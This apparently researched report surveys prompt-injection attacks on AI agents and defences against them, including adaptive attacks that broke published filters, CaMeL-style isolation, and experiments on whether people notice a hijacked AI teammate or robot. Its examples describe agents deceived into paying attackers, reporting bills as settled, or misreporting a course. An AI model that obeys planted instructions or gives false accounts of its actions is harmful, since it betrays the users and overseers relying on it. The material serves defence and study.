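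Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models did best. That is a reason for some caution about that result, though participants did not know which model they were attacking.

### Do twenty attempts help?

Across all models and scenarios, 3.2% of the attempts in the competition succeeded. An outsider can send more than one email, though. If each attempt had this chance and the outcomes were independent, the probability that at least one of twenty would succeed is

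1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁰ ≈ 0.48,

or almost half.

Real attempts are not independent, for several reasons. First, success rates can differ widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. In a made-up example, attacks succeed 32% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others. The average is still 3.2%, but the chance that at least one of twenty attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is only about 10%, because repeated attempts don't help on the other nine tasks in ten.

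Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows the same pattern, according to figures VentureBeat took from its system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt to hijack it succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached the same level after about eight attempts and come very close to 100% long before the 200th.

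Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the competition, one attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Finally, a text that has worked once is likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time, although first attempts rarely succeeded. An outsider who finds such a text can send it to thousands of people who use the same agent. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so attackers may benefit from practising on it.

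### Attacks in several steps

*Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested attacks that build up gradually. The researchers' program places false information in the files, web pages and messages that an agent reads during a task, so that a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the user's request. In an early trial, an agent refused to run a script that would delete files, but ran it after the researchers made the script look like a repair that the task required.

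The program revises its story after observing how the agent reacts. The researchers gave the program up to three attempts at each of 576 cases in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent running in an isolated test environment. They also tried a single direct instruction and several earlier methods, of which MUZZLE was the most successful.

| Model controlling the agent | Direct instruction | MUZZLE | Conartist |
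|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 17.7% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 11.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.6% | 17.2% |

All four models would have appeared perfectly secure in a test limited to direct instructions. The agents also completed the user's task in 87% to 92% of the Conartist runs, so many users would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious. Between 13.5% and 21.2% of attacks succeeded in the scenario about the agent's long-term memory.

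For Qwen3.5-Plus, the attack success rate rose from 15.6% after one attempt to 32.1% after three. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after three would have been about 40%, so even an attacker that adapts gained less from repetition than independent attempts would have given.

These rates apply to an attacker who knows the user's task and can rehearse on a copy of the agent. When Rong and colleagues reused their attacks after changing the goal of the user's task, only 3.7% succeeded. When they assigned tasks at random, so that the attacker could not foresee the user's request, 2.8% succeeded. A stranger sending out emails is closer to this situation. However, some requests are easy to guess, such as a summary of the inbox, and preparing and running an attack against OpenClaw cost only 8 to 12 cents on average.

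The team also ran 24 cases in which the agent used a Reddit-style website through its screen. Conartist succeeded in 16 of them with Qwen3.5-Plus and in 4 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. With so few cases, the true success rate for Sonnet 5.5 could plausibly be from 7% to 36%.

Sonnet 5.5 had a better result, but it finished only 10 of the 24 tasks because an additional filter on Anthropic's servers stops the agent when a screenshot looks suspicious. Under the cruder attacks, it finished none. An outsider who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded, just as a single forbidden command was enough to stop the Raven II surgical robot.

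### What developers report about newer models

Developers' own tests show clear progress against planted instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a more recent system card, notes further improvement.

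Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real browsing, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. The scenarios also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

OpenAI added similar results to the system card of GPT-5.6 in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model failed on about 0.05% of attacks written by OpenAI's own automated attacker and entered directly into the chat. It failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The higher rate matters more for an agent that reads email, because an outsider can't normally type into the user's chat.

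A model's security varies with the task and the safeguards, so no single number can measure it. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment but often failed when it operated a screen. There, extra safeguards lowered the attack success rate for 200 attempts only to 57.1%. To judge whether an agent is safe with its email, a company needs results from a similar task with the same tools and safeguards.

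### Have criminals hijacked agents?

Researchers and competition participants carried out all the attacks described so far in this section. The clearest cases of malicious attacks involve tampered software rather than text planted in an email or on a web page.

In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for programmers. The altered software searched programmers' computers for passwords and keys. If an AI coding agent was installed, the software prompted it to help with the search. Thousands of secrets became public. The attackers were already running their own software on these computers, so they used the agents as a ready-made search tool rather than as a way to break in.

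A month later, the company Koi Security reported on an add-on that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. An update had made it secretly copy every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had not done this, so testing the add-on before installing it would not have protected anyone who later accepted the update.

Nobody knows how often criminals succeed with planted text. A successful attack may leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and if the agent sends an email, the mail server's records show only that the user's account sent it. Such crimes may still be rare, because an attacker who cannot predict the user's task will usually fail, and ordinary phishing, which deceives the person directly, requires no knowledge of the agent.

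## Which defences for AI agents hold up?

The defences that have held up best in tests use ordinary program code to limit what an agent can do. Training a model to ignore planted instructions, or filtering what it reads, stops many attacks, but in 2025 researchers broke all twelve published defences they tested by tailoring their attacks to them. But limiting an agent's actions makes it less useful. In a test with open-ended tasks, CaMeL, one of the strictest systems, stopped every attack but also failed every task.

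### Three places to stop an attack

Consider again the office worker's agent and the planted email that tells it to send a contract to an outside address. There are three places to stop this:

1. The developer can train or instruct the model to treat emails as material to summarise, not as orders.
2. A filter can remove the suspicious sentence before the model reads it.
3. The software around the model can refuse to send the contract, whatever the model believes.

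Training and filtering work only if a model recognises the attack. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with an older problem, in which attackers typed database commands into website forms. Developers solved it by fixing the structure of each query before adding the visitor's text, so the database could never run that text as a command. Ordinary language has no such structure, so Narisetty and colleagues argue that instructions have to be separated from data outside the model. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on this principle.

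### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers usually test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can learn from each failure and try something else. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences this way, using programs that kept revising their attacks and a competition with more than 500 people. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. These were the results for some of those against prompt injection:

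| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted parts | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Above 90% |
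| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, and as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences. Many of the messages that got past the filters looked like routine office procedures, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine email. Combining several filters did not solve the problem.

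These rates show that the defences can be broken, but they don't measure how often an outside attacker would succeed. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and their program had access to the suspicion score a filter gave each attempt. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

Other tests had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues got past eight defences more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models with nine different set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it was the only defence that held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This approach suits a password, which the code can search for, but it is harder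 to write code that can check whether a contract is going to the right person.

Developers have since improved their models' training, which is probably a major reason that attacks had low success rates in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two language models, as explained in Willison (2025), *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL has three parts:

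- The privileged model sees the user's request but never the emails or files. It writes a plan in the form of a short computer program.
- The quarantined model reads outside material and extracts what the plan needs, such as an address. It cannot use any tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan. It labels every piece of data and checks a set of rules before each use of a tool.

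Suppose the worker asks for a summary of the new emails. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch them, have the quarantined model summarise them, and display the result. The outsider's order to send the contract reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. The plan has no step for sending email and nothing in the inbox can add one, but the outsider can still distort the summary.

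Now suppose the worker says, "Send the contract to our lawyer. The address is in yesterday's email." The plan already includes sending an email, so the outsider only needs to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL's developers pointed out that Willison's original design had no protection against this.

CaMeL deals with it through labels. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the labels record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything derived from the data keeps a record of its origin. In this example, the labels might look like this:

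| Step in the plan | Result | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch yesterday's email | Email altered by the outsider | Outside sender | Worker and sender |
| Extract the lawyer's address | The outsider's address | Outside sender | Worker and sender |
| Fetch the contract | Contract | Worker's files | Worker and lawyer |
| Send the contract to the address | Stopped by the rules | | |

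Before the last step, the interpreter might check that the address comes from a trusted source, such as the worker's request or address book, and that its owner is allowed to read the contract. The outsider's address fails both checks, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the worker to approve it. If the worker had typed the lawyer's address into the request, the interpreter would have sent the email without asking for approval.

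Rewording the email doesn't help the outsider, because the rules depend on the labels, not the text. But the protection is only as good as the rules, which someone has to write and update. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that this is a burden, and that people who face too many approval requests may stop reading them.

### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

With CaMeL, a model completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents in simulated office, banking and travel settings, compared with 84% without it. CaMeL is designed to stop a particular kind of attack, and no attack of that kind succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues, who report these figures from CaMeL's developers, add that the model used about 2.8 times as much text input and 2.7 times as much output with CaMeL. If AI companies charge by the amount of text, a task that normally costs 10 cents would cost about 28 cents.

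AgentDojo suits CaMeL because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan during the task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a shopping site may ask the agent to log in before it can pay, and the agent has to follow that instruction even though it comes from the site rather than the user. The table shows results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. Progent and DRIFT limit an agent's actions but can adjust the limits during a task.

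| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL fails these tasks because it sets its plan before seeing the website. Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best compromise, but this test used one fixed style of attack. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign 96% of the time with adapted attacks.

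An agent that operates a computer through its screen faces the same difficulty, because it usually looks at the screen before choosing each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write one long plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. These plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The best models kept up to 57% of their normal performance.

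An outsider could not add actions to these plans but could still influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. Rules like those for email are hard to write for clicks, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file.

CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent misleading text, so the worker could still act on a false summary. Its developers found ways to leak information indirectly, too. Suppose a plan opens a web page only if a private file contains a certain name. The page's owner can learn whether the name is there by seeing whether the agent visits, even though the agent never sends the file.

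CaMeL checks each use of a tool separately, just before it happens, so it cannot easily enforce a rule about the whole task, such as that the agent must close every support ticket it opens. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the complete plan against such rules before anything runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets an explanation and can try again.

### How newer defences do against adapted attacks

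Progent is more flexible than CaMeL. A language model decides from the user's request which tools the agent may call and with what inputs, and ordinary code enforces those permissions. The model can update the permissions during the task, so an attacker could target those updates.

Narisetty and colleagues tried to exploit this with an attack that made a harmful action look like a necessary, approved step. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against it. But with Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The test used a small model and one attack template, which may have been too weak to reveal much about Progent.

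Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, ran a broader test of ten defences. Their program planted an attack, saw only how often it succeeded, and revised it up to six times. It did not know which defence it faced. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, these were some of the results:

| Defence | Success rate of fixed attacks | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
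| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits on actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Adapted attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an agent with no defence. Adapting the attack helped against DRIFT, perhaps because DRIFT partly relies on a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task.

PIGuard failed to stop one attack on an agent that a user had asked to pay a bill stored in a file. It removed a planted paragraph that gave the agent orders, but it let through a version written as an ordinary bill with a new account number. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

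Attacks worked best when the user asked the agent to follow instructions in outside material, such as an online to-do list. Adapted attacks against PIGuard succeeded in 54.2% of these cases, compared with 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything. The 54.2% figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases, but users can probably still reduce the risk by naming the payee and the amount themselves.

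CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five main models. The drop may be larger than in the original CaMeL study partly because these were small, cheap models, which may write worse plans.

ROPE, a defence from 2026, blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, comes from an outside source rather than the user. In a test, it lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time on any type of task. These results are promising, but four of the six researchers who ran the test also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be more convincing.

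### Will agents always fall for some attacks?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that looking for instructions hidden in data misses a deeper problem. For example, an email might ask an agent to pay a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is genuine, which a search for hidden instructions doesn't establish.

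They base this on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what conditions it is shared. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. Their argument has three premises:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts about the situation.
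2. The agent cannot check all of these facts before it has to act.
3. An attacker can make a false claim look exactly like a true one.

Imagine two mornings on which the agent receives the same refund email. On one the approval is genuine, and on the other it is forged. If nothing the agent can see or check differs, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, on both mornings. Therefore:

chance of paying the forged request + chance of refusing the genuine one = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

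An agent that pays only 5% of forged requests would also pay only 5% of genuine ones. Better training cannot change this, because the agent has no information that distinguishes the two.

The proof is sound, but it applies only when two such situations exist, and it doesn't show that they always will. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, the two mornings no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this. They predict, but do not prove, that agents will meet more claims they cannot check as agents become more independent.

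Their experiments show that current models are easy to deceive this way. In 150 scenarios, a user asked an email assistant only to read or summarise messages. An attacking program with access to the assistant's standing instructions wrote emails designed to make it send a reply. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the program succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original, unadapted emails succeeded in less than 1%. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. The same emails also worked against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of scenarios.

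Two versions of the PromptGuard filter did little better than chance at distinguishing emails that falsely claimed authority from similar harmless ones. Clearer instructions helped in another test, where a colleague's email combined a permitted task with a request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases, but in none when the user had said that such messages needed approval.

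### Can a deceived agent still be safe?

Deceiving an agent doesn't necessarily cause serious harm. In the main experiment, an attack counted as successful if the assistant tried to send any email, even a harmless confirmation. The user had not asked it to send anything, so removing the email tool for that task would have stopped every attack without making the model harder to deceive.

Some companies now design their systems assuming that an attack will succeed. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells software for controlling agents, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). The company's product limits which tools and data an agent can use and can require a person to approve important steps.

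GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, separates proposing a change from making it. *Under the hood* (2026) describes how GitHub treats an agent as something that may go wrong. By default, the agent can read a project but not change it. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent submits a structured request, such as a request to add a comment. A separate program with its own limited permissions then carries out only the kinds of request that the project's owner has allowed. GitHub concludes that even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, it could not change the project directly.

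Letting an agent read private data can be dangerous too. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, an attack that Noma Security demonstrated in July 2026. An outsider's public message steered an agent that could read private projects and post public comments into leaking private content. Separating proposals from changes does not prevent such a leak if the agent is allowed to post public comments. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside "the lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the attack, so an agent that answers public messages should not have access to private projects.

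Limits also help when an agent must be able to do something risky. Suppose a company lets its agent prepare travel refunds. A separate program checks each approval against the finance records and pays only into employees' registered accounts, up to a total of €2,000 a day. An outsider who forges an approval email gets nothing, because the approval is not in the records. Even if that check fails, the company can lose at most €2,000 a day, and the money goes to its own employees. If the company wanted the agent to pay new suppliers from emailed invoices, it would have to loosen these limits and rely more on the model, or a person, to spot false invoices.

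## Can people tell that their machine partner has been hacked?

Limits enforced in code can stop an attack that nobody has noticed, but many decisions depend on a person noticing a problem. The owners of the hacked Ecovacs vacuums knew something was wrong because strangers were shouting at them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden leaves far fewer signs. When researchers simulated a hijacked AI teammate, fewer than half of the teams dealt with it successfully. Other experiments suggest that people do better when a warning prompts them to check, and that many will do what a robot asks even when they have reason to doubt it.

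### A pilot that misreported its course

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) describes three experiments with a simulated drone. Each team had a pilot, a navigator who planned the route and a photographer who took pictures of targets on the ground. They communicated only by text.

In the third experiment, the navigator and photographer were volunteers who had been told that the pilot was an AI agent. The pilot was a trained experimenter in another room, who used a limited vocabulary to sound like an AI agent. This let the researchers decide when and how the "agent" would go wrong.

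Each team flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. From the second mission on, they faced two kinds of ordinary failure. In one, a screen stopped showing information such as the aircraft's speed, so a teammate had to supply it. In the other, the pilot made a mistake, such as misunderstanding a message or leaving a target before the photographer had taken a picture.

The simulated cyberattack came in the last ten minutes of the last mission. The pilot flew towards a place the team knew was dangerous, while claiming to be doing something else.

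Teams in this experiment overcame 65% of the screen failures and 64% of the pilot's ordinary mistakes, but only 41% of teams overcame the attack. These figures come from a conference talk by one of the researchers, Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*. *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) left the attack out of its statistical analysis of the experiment because the attack happened only once.

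The number of teams differs between sources. Demir, McNeese and Cooke give 20, Grimm and colleagues give 22, and Cooke's slides include both 21 and 22. Only 22 fits the 41% result, because 9 of 22 is 41% and no whole number of teams out of 20 or 21 gives that percentage. With so few teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 61%.

The attack also came in the last mission, which had the most targets. The teams had met the ordinary failures repeatedly but had never seen an attack. Some of the gap may therefore reflect workload, tiredness or lack of practice.

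Experience with a faulty agent doesn't necessarily make people good at correcting it, though. Over the ten missions, teams got better at overcoming screen failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's mistakes.

### Why the attack was hard to notice

The volunteers had some ways to check the pilot's claims. The navigator had planned the route, and everyone had a screen showing the aircraft's status, including its current target and the distance to it. But they had to compare this information with the pilot's messages while doing their own jobs.

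Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, suggest three reasons why teams handled the pilot's ordinary mistakes less well than the screen failures:

- A screen failure was more obvious, because at least one person had to ask the others for the missing information.
- Strange behaviour by the agent took longer to recognise as a failure.
- People may have trusted the agent too much and themselves too little, and so let the failure continue.

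The experiment did not test these explanations separately. All three would probably apply more strongly to the attack, because the pilot's messages were reassuring as well as false. After nine missions with an agent that often misunderstood things, a team could also mistake an attack for another misunderstanding.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, found that people's trust in the simulated agent fell over time and was lowest in the teams that performed worst. Poor results may have caused the distrust rather than the other way round, but in either case distrust alone did not seem to protect the teams or correct the agent.

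Communication seems to matter more. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* compares a successful team with an unsuccessful one. The successful team exchanged more messages during every kind of failure and overcame them all, including the attack. In the other team, the photographer may not have noticed the attack. Two teams are too few to establish the point, but a later experiment gives it some support.

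In that experiment, Grimm and colleagues divided 30 new teams into three groups. The first group had standard training. In the second, the pilot coached people during a practice mission by sharing and requesting information promptly. The researchers told the third group that the agent was imperfect and still under development, and encouraged them to keep repeating messages if it did not respond.

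To overcome the attack this time, the navigator or photographer had to report that the aircraft was off its route and heading for an enemy area. The coached teams overcame more of the pilot's failures than those with standard training, but the teams warned about the agent's faults showed no clear improvement. The comparison combined the attack with two ordinary misunderstandings, so it doesn't show how much coaching helped against the attack alone. The results suggest that a general warning about unreliable AI is a weak defence, and that people need practice telling one another what they see.

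Simply believing a teammate is a machine can also reduce this kind of exchange. In the first of the three experiments, every pilot was an ordinary volunteer, but the researchers told half of the 20 teams that their pilot was an AI agent. Those teams liked the pilot more and found the work less demanding, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. A team that talks less about its plans may have fewer chances to notice that the aircraft is not following them.

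### When the alarm stays silent

People might do better if software monitored for attacks and warned them. In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) tested this with 32 air force officers who operated an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated scenarios. A detector called a sentinel could alert them to a cyberattack, but it sometimes missed one or raised a false alarm.

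The false alarms did little harm: the officers' response was highly desirable in 95.3% of these cases. The missed attacks caused more trouble. The officers became more suspicious even without an alert, looked for more information and took longer to respond. The researchers classed 21.9% of the responses as over-reliance on the system and another 17.2% as less desirable.

These percentages match 61, 14 and 11 out of 64 responses, which would mean each officer faced two scenarios of each type. If the two groups of poor responses do not overlap, about 39% of responses to missed attacks were poor, compared with about 5% for false alarms.

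It may seem to follow that a detector should raise the alarm at the slightest sign of trouble. By these figures, one missed attack led to as many poor responses as about eight false alarms:

(14 + 11) / (64 − 61) = 25 / 3 ≈ 8.

So if the more sensitive detector raises fewer than eight extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches, it would probably lead to fewer poor responses. This estimate leaves out poor responses to attacks that the detector catches. It could be worth accepting more false alarms than that if a missed attack might kill someone and a false alarm only wastes a few minutes.

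But the officers saw only a few alerts and had reason to take each one seriously. If there were hundreds of false alarms for each attack, as with the camera system for factory arms, people might check less carefully, and the 95.3% would no longer apply.

An alert together with a real attack made the officers more suspicious, but an alert alone did not. In a doctoral dissertation on the same subject, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay concludes that an alert can instead prompt people to search more widely for information, which may then make them suspicious.

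An alert should therefore give the operator something specific to check, such as "The reported position differs from the external tracker by 40 metres", rather than just "Possible cyberattack". The evidence also has to come from outside the suspect machine, since an attacker who controls a robot may be able to suppress its warnings. Because a detector will miss some attacks, operators should know that the absence of an alert doesn't prove that the machine is safe.

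Gay and colleagues found that more suspicious officers generally made worse decisions and took longer to make them, though the harder scenarios may have caused both the suspicion and the poor performance. Still, an operator who doubts everything will be slow, so a warning should help people settle their doubts quickly as well as raise them.

### Doing what a robot asks

An attacker could also use a hacked robot to influence the people around it. Several experiments have tested how readily people go along with an unfamiliar or unreliable robot, but no experiment on this kind of influence has used a hacked one.

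In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in through. All 26 participants followed it, although half had seen the same robot guide them badly a few minutes earlier. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave through the door they had come in by.

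Some participants may have suspected that the emergency was staged, or assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger, so people in a burning building might behave differently. But participants still followed the robot just after seeing it fail, which suggests that people may not notice a hacked robot by its mistakes.

Serena Booth and colleagues at Harvard University tested whether a robot could get into a locked student dormitory by asking passers-by to let it in. Their results, published in 2017, depended heavily on who was asked and what the robot appeared to be doing:

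| Situation | Let the robot in |
|---|---|
| Person alone, plain robot | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Group of people, plain robot | 10 of 14 groups (71%) |
| Person alone, robot delivering food | 16 of 21 (76%) |

The delivery company was fictional, so a believable reason for the robot to be there was enough to persuade most people. Of the 15 individuals and groups who mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, 13 helped it anyway.

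The security company Kaspersky and researchers at Ghent University reported similar results in 2019, from tests with about 50 people. When a small social robot asked staff to let it into a secure area of a building, 40% did. In a separate test, the robot chatted with people and got personal details from all but one of them, at about one detail a minute. These included dates of birth and first cars, which some websites use as security questions. Kaspersky sells security products, so it benefits from such findings, but they are consistent with the Harvard results and with the experiment in which the humanoid iCub asked people for sensitive information.

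A familiar robot might be more persuasive than these unfamiliar ones. Hospital staff are used to opening doors for a delivery robot, and a family may talk freely in front of a home robot. An attacker who takes over such a machine can exploit that trust and may not need to make it do anything unusual.

A building's owner should therefore not rely on passers-by to judge whether a robot belongs there. The door can check the robot's credentials, and staff can have a rule never to let in a robot that fails this check. This would stop an unknown robot with a convincing story, though not a hacked robot with valid credentials.

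### Approving an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents ask their user for permission before doing something risky, such as running a command or sending an email. This gives the user a chance to catch a hijacked agent, but only if they examine each request.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The company saw a risk that people would stop paying attention to what they were approving, a problem known as approval fatigue.

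The approval rate doesn't show whether users read each request or click "yes" out of habit, because most requests are harmless. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, a user who checked everything perfectly would still approve 99.9% of requests. To measure attention, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the planted requests users approve.

Other figures Anthropic published in February 2026 show that many people stop reviewing individual requests. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong.

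Interrupting an agent while it works may be a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, which often become visible as the work goes on. It is less suitable for a hijacked agent, which may need only one action to send a secret file to an outsider, before the user can interrupt.

Even a careful user can be deceived. Approving an action protects people only if the system performs the action it showed and gives accurate reasons for it. The coding agents deceived by falsified data did not give accurate reasons.

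Asking users for approval less often may help. If limits in code handle the clear cases, the user has to judge only the rest, such as a payment to a new supplier. The approval request should then show details from the payment system rather than the agent's description of them, so that the user can check the account number against the supplier's records.

Anthropic uses a second AI model to approve routine actions in Claude Code. In the company's tests on a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second model missed 17%. That could still be better than a tired user would do, but nobody has published a comparison under the same conditions.

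### Test tasks with known answers

A team could test its members instead of waiting for people to become suspicious. *DASH* (Wan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) proposes "bait tasks", which look like ordinary work but have answers that only the command centre knows. A member who gets one wrong may have been compromised.

They simulated a surveillance team of unmanned ground vehicles, an AI agent that classifies the vehicles' pictures, and a human analyst who helps when the AI is uncertain. An attacker could hack a vehicle, plant a backdoor in the AI or manipulate the analyst. DASH works like this:

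1. The command centre compares the members' answers. When the AI and the analyst agree about a picture, everyone involved gains trust, and when they disagree, everyone loses some.
2. If a member's trust score falls below 0.3, the command centre gives that member a bait task. A vehicle might have to photograph an object that someone has placed there for the purpose, and the analyst might receive a picture whose contents are already known.
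3. A member who passes gets a trust score of 1 again.
4. If a member fails, the command centre reinstalls the vehicle's software, retrains the AI or replaces the analyst. A substitute takes over in the meantime.

The bait task helps identify who is at fault, which can't be determined from a disagreement alone. If a hacked AI keeps contradicting an honest analyst, both become less trusted, but the analyst should pass the bait task.

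The trust score is

trust = (tasks with agreement + 10) / (all tasks + 10) × e^(−0.001 × *t*),

where *t* is the time since the last successful test. In the paper's procedure, *t* goes up by one with each task. A member whose answers never match the others' would fall below 0.3 after 23 tasks. One whose answers match half the time would take about 530 tasks, because the first part of the formula settles near 0.5 and only the slow decay over time brings the score down further. An attacker who interferes only occasionally could therefore avoid a test for a long time, unless the command centre also schedules tests regardless of trust, as the paper suggests for analysts.

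### How well did DASH work?

The paper's headline figure for mission success under heavy attack is about 80% in one place and about 60% in another, and its detailed results give a third figure. The attack rate in the table runs from 0 (no attacks) to 1 (the maximum).

| Part of the paper | Conditions | Missions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "High attack rates", with no number | About 80% |
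| Results | Attack rate 0.4, members at their most vulnerable | Over 80% |
| Results | Attack rate 1, members at normal vulnerability | About 70% |
| Conclusion | Attack rate 1 | About 60% |

The abstract's 80% success rate probably comes from the test with unusually vulnerable members. The abstract says this was eight times the success rate of a team with no defences, and such a team succeeded about 10% of the time in that test. The attack rate there was moderate, so the phrase "high attack rates" is misleading. The 60% figure is for the maximum attack rate, where the results section gives 70%. The paper does not explain the difference, so 60% to 70% is the fairest summary for the heaviest attacks.

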